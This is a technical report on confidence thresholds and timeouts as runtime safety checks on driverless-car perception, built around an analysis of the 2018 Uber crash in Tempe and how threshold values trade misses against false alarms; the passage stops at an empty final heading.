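# Confidence thresholds and time-bounded rules as safety constraints on learned perception in driverless cars

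## What does a safety monitor check in a driverless car's perception?

A driverless car recognises its surroundings with neural networks, programs that engineers train on labelled examples because nobody can write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The rest of the software steers and brakes according to the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and loose objects that the networks report. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues point out in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that methods for proving that a network behaves correctly do not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. Engineers therefore add a safety monitor, a separate and much simpler component that checks the networks' outputs while the car drives and can trigger a cautious response. Two of the simplest checks are the confidence threshold, which tests whether the network's score for an output is high enough,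 and the time-bounded rule, which tests whether something has happened within a set time, for instance whether an obstacle's label has settled.

A driverless car's safety depends heavily on its perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested one simulated car three times in the same 54 scenarios. Using the simulator's own record of where everything was, the car finished all 54 safely. Using a learned perception module instead, it finished only 9 safely, and the other 45 ended badly, for example in a collision with the vehicle in front. The third test added a component that corrects the perception module's output while the car drives, and 33 of those 45 scenarios then ended safely. The controllers were the same throughout, so the failures came from perception, although 54 simulated scenarios can't measure the risk on real roads.

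### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or about 45 mph). Its perception runs at 10 frames per second, so the car moves 2 m between frames. It first detects a stationary object in its lane when the object is 60 m ahead. At constant speed, the car would reach the object in 3 seconds, or 30 frames.

The car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the robotaxi operator Waymo, describes how these sensors complement each other. Lidar captures three-dimensional shape, and cameras capture details such as the text of a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Radar tracks velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust.

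The sensor data goes to the detector, the network that finds objects and gives each one a box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The classifier, the part of perception that chooses the class, gives the object ahead four scores: pedestrian 0.40, cyclist 0.35, vehicle 0.15 and debris 0.10. The highest-scoring class becomes the label, so the first frame yields "pedestrian, 0.40". Small changes in the image can reverse the narrow lead over cyclist, and the label changes from frame to frame, which is called label flicker. A score of 0.40 means a 40% chance of being right only if the network is calibrated, meaning that outputs with that score are right about 40% of the time.

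Flicker is easy to find in real data. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) shows a few frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, labeled by a detector called SqueezeDet. In the second frame, the detector labels one road user a cyclist with a score of 0.57. In the next frame, about 0.04 seconds later, it labels the same road user a pedestrian.

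A tracker links detections of the same object across frames into a track with its own identity number. Path prediction then uses the track and the object's label to estimate where the object will go. A pedestrian may step sideways at any moment, a cyclist will more likely continue along the road, and debris will probably stay put. The planner picks a trajectory that avoids the predicted paths, and the controller turns that trajectory into steering and braking. An unstable label therefore disrupts prediction and planning, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had not classified consistently.

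Current systems do not always separate these stages. Waymo has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both readable objects and embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use internally. Waymo keeps the readable objects partly to validate safety while the car drives. Some competitors use a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this introduces risks, though Waymo competes with those companies. For a monitor, it matters whether such a network outputs any labels or scores. Some do, including the end-to-end model that Bansal and colleagues used in their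 tests, which outputs its object detections and lane estimates.

### What reaches the monitor, and what does not

At each frame, the monitor receives a short record for every object. In the format that Hekmatnejad and colleagues use, each record holds an identity number, a class, a probability and the object's geometry, and each frame has a time stamp. At 0.0 s, the record for the object ahead has the class pedestrian, a probability of 0.40 and a box at 60 m in the car's lane. A tenth of a second later, the box is at 58 m and the class may well be cyclist.

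A monitor that works from these records alone can check only whether they look trustworthy, based on whether the score is high and the labels agree over time. It can't check whether they are correct, because a car on the road has no ground truth, the reference description of what was really there that comes with test datasets. If the classifier labels a cyclist "vehicle" with a score of 0.95 for thirty frames in a row, the error passes both checks. The monitor also can't catch an object that the detector never reports, because that object produces no record.

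A perception system can also lose track of an object it has already detected. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a rare fault in Zoox robotaxis. A vehicle that had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 m/s, could set off again while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. A monitor won't raise an alarm about such a loss unless it has a rule for tracks that vanish.

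### The safety monitor as engineers define it

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety monitor as a component that checks whether the system violates specific safety properties and triggers corrective action when it does. The idea comes from dependability engineering, the discipline of building systems that people can justifiably rely on. The paper places the monitor under fault tolerance, which assumes that faults will happen and aims to keep them from ending in catastrophe. The monitor also has to be simple, since its reliability depends on that. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a runtime monitor periodically evaluates a system and raises an alert when it misbehaves. An alert is little use by itself in a car with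 nobody at the wheel, so the definition should include corrective action.

This can work well for a factory robot, whose safety objective is that it must not collide with a human. Engineers turn that objective into a test the monitor can run, which compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest object its laser senses. If the object is too close, the robot stops. Aircraft use a more elaborate version. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one, which is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the plane inside the earlier design's flight envelope.

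Both cases depend on a simple second way to reach an acceptable answer, which seldom exists for a camera image. Engineers use machine learning for perception because they cannot state concisely what output should follow from what input, and the same difficulty applies to specifying a monitor. A raw pixel value carries no usable information about whether a collision is coming. A laser return does, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom an emergency braking system should stop the car, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing slightly may be enough. Stopping for everything would make the car nearly useless. A second neural network could interpret the image separately, but it would also need to be verified.

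### Reading the outputs, or bringing other evidence

The simplest approach is to monitor the network's own outputs. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) tested a research tool that does this, called PerceMon, in a driving simulator. A detector called YOLO draws boxes on the camera image, a tracker gives each box an identity, and the monitor checks the results against a set of rules. One rule requires any object that scores above 0.8 and lies away from the edges of the image to have also been present in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. The rule exists because detectors often lose an object for a frame or report it with a sudden drop in confidence. The monitor never examines the image itself, so it can detect inconsistencies among the outputs but can't tell whether they match what is on the road.

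A monitor with independent evidence can catch obstacles that the main system misses. Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, gives the safety layer a lidar-based obstacle detector that uses classical geometry and no learning. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm, so the guarantee covers only taller obstacles as distance increases. If the main system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are static or moving away. It covers only whether an obstacle exists, so the detector could confirm that something is standing in the lane 60 m ahead but not whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

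Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on machine-learning outputs, because an error in the network could then spread to the component meant to catch it. Bansal and colleagues prove that one exception is harmless under their assumptions. The layer may use an output such as lane markings if neither that output nor the obstacle detector depends on the other, and it can then ignore obstacles in distant lanes. A monitor that uses a classifier's score to judge its label is much harder to justify, because the same network produces both and they may be wrong together.

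In certified control, proposed by Jackson and colleagues, the monitor checks a certificate that the main controller must provide, rather than doing any perception itself. The certificate contains the controller's proposed action and sensor readings that support it. The sensor units sign the readings, so the controller can choose which ones to include but cannot forge them. The scheme exploits the fact that checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. *Planning to Stop* (2026) groups it with proof-carrying code, an older technique for making evidence independently checkable.

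To keep driving ahead, the controller must give the monitor a set of lidar points, leaving out those it has classified as snowflakes. Each lidar reading is physical evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the point of reflection. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the car's stopping distance, that the points span the whole cross-section of the lane, and that the gaps between them are below a set size. If all three conditions hold, no obstacle both taller and wider than the gaps can be within stopping distance. If the controller has misclassified a fallen branch as snow and dropped its points, the gap they leave is too large and the monitor rejects the action. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches, and it behaved as intended. The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and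 the researchers verified it by hand.

That is a small demonstration, and the certificate has gaps. The monitor can miss a tall, very thin object, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size. In the running example, the monitor would prevent the car from driving on once the object came within stopping distance, whatever its label. This is valuable, but it does not change the label. Ferreira and colleagues likewise say that extra sensors help with geometric tasks, but that simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification.

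Companies have built independent checks, mostly of the planned trajectory, into cars on the road. Zoox (2026) describes a collision check with its own perception and algorithms, and The Next Web (2026) reports that this check can veto the main system's plan. NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end AI system with a parallel classical safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Waymo has a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, but this layer is itself AI-based, so it meets the demand for simplicity less well.

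### Two rules for an unsettled label

For the label itself, then, a monitor often has little to go on except the classifier's own outputs. The two rules make use of them as follows:

- Treat the label as unresolved if its score is below a threshold.
- If the object is unresolved for longer than a set time, slow down.

Any threshold above 0.40 makes the object's first label, pedestrian, unresolved, but the box stays in place and the planner still has an obstacle to avoid. Some systems instead use a threshold to discard low-scoring detections, which is far riskier with an obstacle. The second rule is a timeout. It needs the time stamp to measure how long the object has been unresolved and the track identity to establish that it is still the same object. If the tracker loses the object and gives it a new identity, a simple timeout restarts. Slowing down is one of several possible fallback actions.

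### Misses and false alarms

Perception can miss a real obstacle or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not there. The monitor that checks perception can fail in the same two ways. It misses when it does not flag a real perception error, and it raises a false alarm when it flags correct perception. Ferreira and colleagues list a rate for each failure, namely the share of invalid inputs that a monitor lets through and the share of valid inputs that it rejects.

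Nobody can count wrong labels or false alarms while the car is driving, because the monitor receives the same record whether the label is right or wrong. For example, the threshold rule flags the object at 60 m, which is labelled "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.40. The flag is correct if the object is a cyclist, but a false alarm if it is a pedestrian.

A rule that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. Right labels tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a higher threshold makes the monitor flag more of both. With a shorter timeout, the car reacts sooner to an object whose label will never settle, but it also reacts to one whose label would have settled a frame later.

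Jackson and colleagues describe the same conflict for a simple lidar monitor. If the monitor intervenes only when at least 10% of the lidar points show something within a critical distance, it misses a motorcycle that covers fewer points. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but falling snow could then trigger the brakes on an empty road. The paper gives the threshold for the snow problem as 90%, which looks like a mistake, since a monitor with that threshold would hardly ever intervene. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better information reduces both. A snow filter would reduce both, but a conventional monitor has to include the filter itself, which makes the monitor hard to verify.

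False alarms can reduce safety as well as comfort, because emergency braking on a motorway is dangerous when nothing is ahead. Misses also differ in severity, which a simple count of monitor errors does not reflect. Ferreira and colleagues contrast failing to detect a pedestrian crossing the road with labelling a tree as a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour.

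## What happened when a car's classifier kept changing its mind?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was not at a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

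The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels the system assigned to Herzberg, timed to a tenth of a second, and the paths it predicted for her. That record makes it possible to work out what a simple rule about changing labels would have done that night.

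### The last 5.6 seconds

In the timeline below, "other" is the system's label for an unknown object. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The remaining distances are the author's own estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
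|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | vehicle (radar) | no path predicted |
| 5.2 | 100 m | other (first lidar detection) | static |
| 4.2 | 80 m | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 74 m | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
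| 1.5 | 28 m | other | static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 4 m | bicycle | in the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | under 1 m | bicycle | operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash. However, it did not recognise an emergency until 4.4 seconds after the first detection. Its only response to her in that time was a plan to steer round her, which became impossible after 0.3 seconds. The car slowed slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

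The system never labelled her a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributed this to the software being able to classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, however, the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere but did not expect them to cross the road there. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, also reported that the design took no account of jaywalkers. The NTSB is not entirely consistent, because both of its reports also attribute the failure to label her correctly to the missing crosswalk.

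### How a new label erased her movement

The system predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to the object's class and from the object's tracking history, the places where the system had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. When the class changed, the system stopped using the history and predicted the path from the new class alone.

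At 4.2 seconds before impact, Herzberg's label changed from "other" to "vehicle". With no history to draw on, the system predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds the label had held long enough for the system to predict movement, but it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle would. The label then began to alternate between the two. Each time it changed, the system went back to predicting that she would stay still, and each time the vehicle label held briefly, the system again predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The same thing happened when the label became "bicycle".

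All this time Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when the radar first detected her, and in the right-hand lane when the car hit her. Based on the lane widths, she covered roughly 9 m in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk (the author's estimate). A straight line through her earlier positions would have led into the car's path, but Uber had designed the system to ignore those positions whenever the label had just changed.

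The label "other" made matters worse. The system assigned no goal to objects with this label, treated them as static, and disregarded them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. The system's failure to identify her therefore made the car less cautious around her, when it should have made it more cautious.

A steady label might not have saved her. Whenever the label held for a few tenths of a second, the predicted path was wrong, because the system expected a bicycle in a lane to ride along it. The NTSB gives three reasons for the failed prediction: the system never identified her as a pedestrian, it dropped her tracking history each time it changed her label, and it had no goal to assign to someone crossing between junctions. With a steady "bicycle" label and a full history, the system might have corrected the path, but the NTSB did not test this in either of its reports.

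### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system located Herzberg fully within the car's lane. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². In an emergency, the software held back any planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path or the operator took control.

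Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the prototype brake or swerve violently. Action suppression was a time-bounded rule that required a hazard to last one second before the car could brake for it. Such a rule filters out errors that disappear within the second, but it also delays the response to every real hazard by one second. In Tempe, the car went from 22 m away to 4 m away during that second.

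When the one-second suppression ended, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision while staying within the two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber relied on the operator to intervene when the software did not brake hard, but according to the final report, the system did not alert her when suppression began, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's account. Her only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

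The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a prototype that makes many errors. It objected to combining this delay with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they removed a layer of protection.

### How much road the car needed to stop

The limits on braking and jerk determine how late the car could have started to brake and still stopped in time. The calculation below is this report's, not the NTSB's, and assumes that the brakes respond at once. The car starts at *v* = 20.1 m/s (45 mph). Its deceleration increases at jerk *j* until it reaches *a* = 7 m/s², then stays constant.

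- With *j* = 5 m/s³, the build-up takes *a*/*j* = 1.4 seconds. The car loses *a*²/2*j* = 4.9 m/s in that time and covers *va*/*j* − *a*³/6*j*² = 25.9 m.
- It then has 15.2 m/s left to lose at a constant 7 m/s², which takes 15.2²/(2 × 7) = 16.5 m.
- The total is about 42 m.

After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. Braking then reaches its maximum in 0.35 seconds and 6.9 m, and the rest of the stop takes 25.5 m, for a total of about 32 m. The earlier, gentler limit adds 10 m to the stopping distance, although the maximum braking is the same.

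The car was 42 m from the point of impact about 2.2 seconds before the collision, and 32 m away about 1.7 seconds before it. The system first placed Herzberg even partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. By then the car had passed both points, so it was too late to stop under either jerk limit.

Without action suppression, the car would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. Under the original limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking force would have been building up for most of the remaining distance. With the later jerk limit as well, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

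The XC90 came with Volvo's own pedestrian detection and automatic emergency braking, which was quicker than Uber's system and the closest thing this car had to an independent safety monitor. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequency and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the simulations this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. These are the manufacturer's results, but the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a crossing dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

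### Four timeouts on the same record

A timeout could have acted earlier, while the label was still changing. Suppose a monitor slows the car when an object's label has been unsettled for 1.5 seconds, an illustrative value. The label counts as settled once the object has kept one named class, such as vehicle or bicycle, for a full second. The table applies the 1.5-second limit to the Tempe record with four ways of running the clock, two of which use their own tests for whether a label has settled.

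| How the clock runs | When it fires | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at the first lidar detection and runs until the label settles | 3.7 s before impact | about 70 m |
| Restarts at every change of label | never | none |
| Runs only while the label is "other", so any named class counts as resolved | never | none |
| Runs only while the system predicts that the object is in the car's path | at impact | none |

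The clock that starts at the first lidar detection works because a change of label can't reset it. It would have timed out while the classifier was still switching labels, and the car could then have stopped within 70 m by braking at a little over 3 m/s². That is well within Uber's ordinary limits, so action suppression would never have begun. A timeout of about 3 seconds could also have worked, but it would have left only the 42 m the car needed to stop, with no margin.

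If the monitor restarts its timer whenever the label changes, frequent label changes prevent it from raising an alarm. Herzberg's label never stayed the same for 1.5 seconds, and the longest it went unchanged was the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Restarting the timer repeats Uber's error of treating a relabelled object as a new one.

Counting any named class as resolved fails for a different reason, which is that the clock stops whenever the system calls her a vehicle or a bicycle, even though neither label is right. Her longest recorded spell as "other" lasted 1.0 second, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. With a timeout shorter than that, both this version and the restarting clock would have fired more than 80 m before impact. But such a short timeout would probably also make them fire at many harmless objects that the classifier needs a moment to identify.

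Restricting the timeout to objects in the car's predicted path would keep the car from slowing for every unclear shape beside the road. But in Tempe, the clock could not have started until 1.5 seconds before impact, because the changing classifications had already made the path prediction unreliable. Even if the monitor had counted all the time since the first lidar detection and fired as soon as Herzberg appeared partly in the lane, the car would have had 28 m, which is less than either stopping distance.

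A safer restriction would include any object that could reach the car's lane in time, given its position and how fast a person can walk. At 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg had just entered the neighbouring lane, which is 4.1 m wide. At her pace she needed about 2.5 seconds to cross it, so this restriction would have included her.

The label "bicycle" held for 1.1 seconds, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. A monitor that accepts any class after one stable second would have accepted it 1.6 seconds before impact, just before Herzberg reached the car's lane. Even the version that works has this weakness, and its timeout helps only because it fires well before that point.

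Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who cite this crash as a reason for having such rules, suggest a stricter one. A new object must have a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. Herzberg's label became "vehicle" just as the second after her first lidar detection ran out. It began to alternate 3.8 seconds before impact, so a monitor enforcing this rule would have triggered by then. The researchers also offer a looser version that requires the right class in four frames out of five. We can't test that version with the NTSB's table, which lists changes of label rather than individual frames.

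This exercise can expose a rule that would have failed, but it can't show that a rule is good enough to use, because a monitor that slowed the car for everything would also pass. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and judging a rule fairly would require knowing how often labels flickered harmlessly on those trips, which the NTSB reports don't include. In this case, *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an analysis of conflicting goals in automated vehicles, argues that slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe, since there were no other cars on the road. It also cautions that findings from this crash won't apply to all accidents.

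The NTSB published the classifier's labels without their confidence scores, so a confidence threshold can't be tested on this record. The labels may have alternated because two classes had nearly equal scores, in which case a threshold would have flagged Herzberg early. But a classifier can also switch between two labels while giving each a high score.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed both design choices. The software now used all of an object's earlier positions to predict its path, even after the label changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber first shortened the action suppression delay, then removed it, and let the car brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency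 braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the company and covers only speeds of up to 25 mph. It is little help in estimating how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

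Uber also simulated the crash using that night's sensor data and its software from September 2018. It reported that the newer software would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she was crossing into the car's path. The car would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The NTSB published this result but did not run the simulation.

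The simulation also included many changes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. Because the new classifier gets the label right, the simulation didn't test whether the new path prediction would have worked if the label had kept changing.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the software as the probable cause. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

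The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to guard against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the tendency of people supervising an automated system to pay less attention to it, particularly when it seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB treated the software's flaws as risks that Uber should have anticipated and managed. Uber's operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered such encounters.

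The NTSB's list of factors also included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems. The operator was charged with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

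## How does a confidence threshold work, and how is its value chosen?

A confidence threshold is applied to scores, and the Tempe record has none, so the example here is the stationary object 60 m ahead. Its scores in the first frame were 0.40 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist, 0.15 for vehicle and 0.10 for debris.

### From raw outputs to scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class. These numbers can be negative and have no upper limit. Suppose that they are 1.39 for pedestrian, 1.25 for cyclist, 0.41 for vehicle and 0 for debris. A softmax layer turns raw outputs into scores by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each one, which makes every number positive, and then dividing each result by the total. For class *k* with raw output *z*ₖ, the score is

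*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

In the example, the exponentials are about 4.0, 3.5, 1.5 and 1.0. They add up to 10, and dividing each by 10 gives the four scores.

Softmax scores always add up to 1, so the four known classes split the full total even when an object is unlike anything in the training data. The scores also depend on the scale of the raw outputs. If training had made all of them twice as large, the ranking would be the same but the top score would be 0.51 instead of 0.40. The formula does not ensure that the scores are calibrated. Park, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* that networks' scores are often too high, which is why engineers calibrate them afterwards on labelled examples not used in training.

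### Deleting a box or doubting a label

A detector proposes many more boxes than there are objects. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran the widely used detector YOLOv8x on everyday photographs. After they removed duplicate boxes and those that scored below 0.001, an average of 51 boxes per image remained, with up to 741 in a single image. The detector uses an output threshold to discard most of these. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, define this threshold as the level below which the system ignores predicted objects. The default in YOLOv8x's software is 0.25.

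A safety monitor uses a different threshold, which this report calls a trust threshold. When a label scores below it, the monitor keeps the object and marks the label as unresolved. Park and colleagues describe a robot that uses this kind of threshold. A network predicts from a camera image whether an action such as moving forward is safe, and the robot continues only if the network's confidence is above the threshold.

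People often call both the output threshold and the trust threshold "the confidence threshold", but raising them has opposite effects. A higher output threshold deletes more boxes, so the car reacts to fewer things, while a higher trust threshold means that more labels count as unresolved and the car slows down more often. An engineer who raises "the confidence threshold" to be safe may therefore make the car less cautious.

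The detector also applies its output threshold before passing objects to the monitor, so the monitor never receives the deleted ones. If the detector uses the top class score as the score of the whole box, an output threshold of 0.5 deletes the object at 60 m, whose top score is 0.40. The monitor then has no label to mark as unresolved and no track on which to start a timeout, and the planner treats the lane as empty. An output threshold of 0.25 would keep the object, and a trust threshold of 0.7 would then flag it. Some detectors avoid this problem by giving each box a separate score for whether it contains an object at all, so they don't delete an object just because its class is uncertain.

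### The score depends on the question

With a trust threshold of 0.7, the monitor marks the object as unresolved because its best label scores only 0.40. But the car has to brake for a pedestrian, a cyclist or a stationary vehicle in its lane, so the braking decision depends on whether the object is any kind of road user. The classes are mutually exclusive, so their scores can be added to give a road-user score of 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.90. A rule that checks only the top label therefore marks the object as unresolved even though the scores leave little doubt that it is a road user.

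Label flicker also has little effect on the sum. If the next frame gives pedestrian 0.34 and cyclist 0.41, the label changes but "some road user" still scores 0.90.

The summed score can't replace the top label everywhere, because path prediction still depends on whether the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. A monitor can check both the summed score and the top label's score. If "some road user" scores high but no single class does, the car can prepare to brake while its planner allows for several possible paths. The remaining 0.10 is the score for debris, which the car may also have to avoid, so it isn't evidence that the lane is clear.

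Adding scores is safe only when they come from a softmax layer. YOLOv8x calculates each class score separately with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), so the sum of three scores for one box can exceed 1.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (*Conformal Risk Control*, 2022) tested moving to a broader class on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose classes form a tree up to 14 levels deep. Their method starts from the top-scoring class, adds up the scores of all the classes in each broader category above it, and returns a category whose total reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that the answer would be off by at most 5% of the tree's depth on average, and measured an average error of 4.99%.

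A classifier can also output a list of classes. One method adds classes, highest score first, until their total score passes a limit. If the limit is 0.8 and pedestrian and cyclist total 0.75, the method also adds the next class, vehicle. Andéol and colleagues argue that a list of three classes can still be informative if they call for a similar response, such as pedestrian, animal and cyclist for a driverless car.

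### A threshold from the cost of errors

One way to choose the threshold's value is to start with how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one missed obstacle is as bad as *λ* false alarms, and the score *p* of a box is calibrated, meaning it equals the probability that the box contains a real object.

- If the detector keeps the box, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
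- If it deletes the box, it misses a real object with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *λp*.

Keeping the box is better when 1 − *p* ≤ *λp*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *λ*). If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms (*λ* = 99), the output threshold should be 0.01.

The same reasoning gives the trust threshold, with the monitor's errors in place of the detector's. Here *p* is the probability that a label is right. Flagging the label raises a needless alarm with probability *p*, while trusting it lets an error through with probability 1 − *p*. If an unflagged error is as bad as *λ* needless alarms, the monitor should trust the label only when *λ*(1 − *p*) ≤ *p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

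| One miss is as bad as | The detector keeps boxes scoring at least | The monitor trusts labels scoring at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 false alarms | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 false alarms | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99 false alarms | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The more serious a miss is, the further apart the two thresholds should be.

The table can also be read in reverse, since a threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the scores are calibrated, YOLOv8x's default of 0.25 implies that a miss is only three times as bad, and a threshold of 0.5 implies that the two are equally bad. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Thresholds and Domain-Specific Benchmarks for Explainable Multi-Task Classification*, report that 0.5 is the usual setting in networks that predict driving actions and the reasons for them. They tried other values in steps of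 0.1 to find the best F1 score, and recommend searching between 0.3 and 0.5. The F1 score combines precision (the share of positive outputs that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the network finds).

Choosing a threshold by F1 implicitly assumes how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues calculate that, for their model of YOLOv8x's detections, the best F1 score corresponds to *λ* ≈ 1.8. Even F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, corresponds to only about 6.2. Few people would accept missing a pedestrian to avoid two false alarms, so F1 is a poor guide for an obstacle detector.

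Under the cost rule with *λ* = 99, the detector keeps even boxes that are false 99 times out of 100, and the car can't brake hard for each of them. The rule also requires scores to be well calibrated near the threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, the detector must distinguish boxes that are real 1% of the time from boxes that are real 0.1% of the time, and checking this takes thousands of low-scoring examples. Finally, a single *λ* treats every miss as equally serious, whether it is a child 15 m ahead or a parked car at 80 m. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a very similar case, the costs of disengaging an autopilot, to illustrate how hard it can be to assign meaningful costs to errors.

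### Declining to answer

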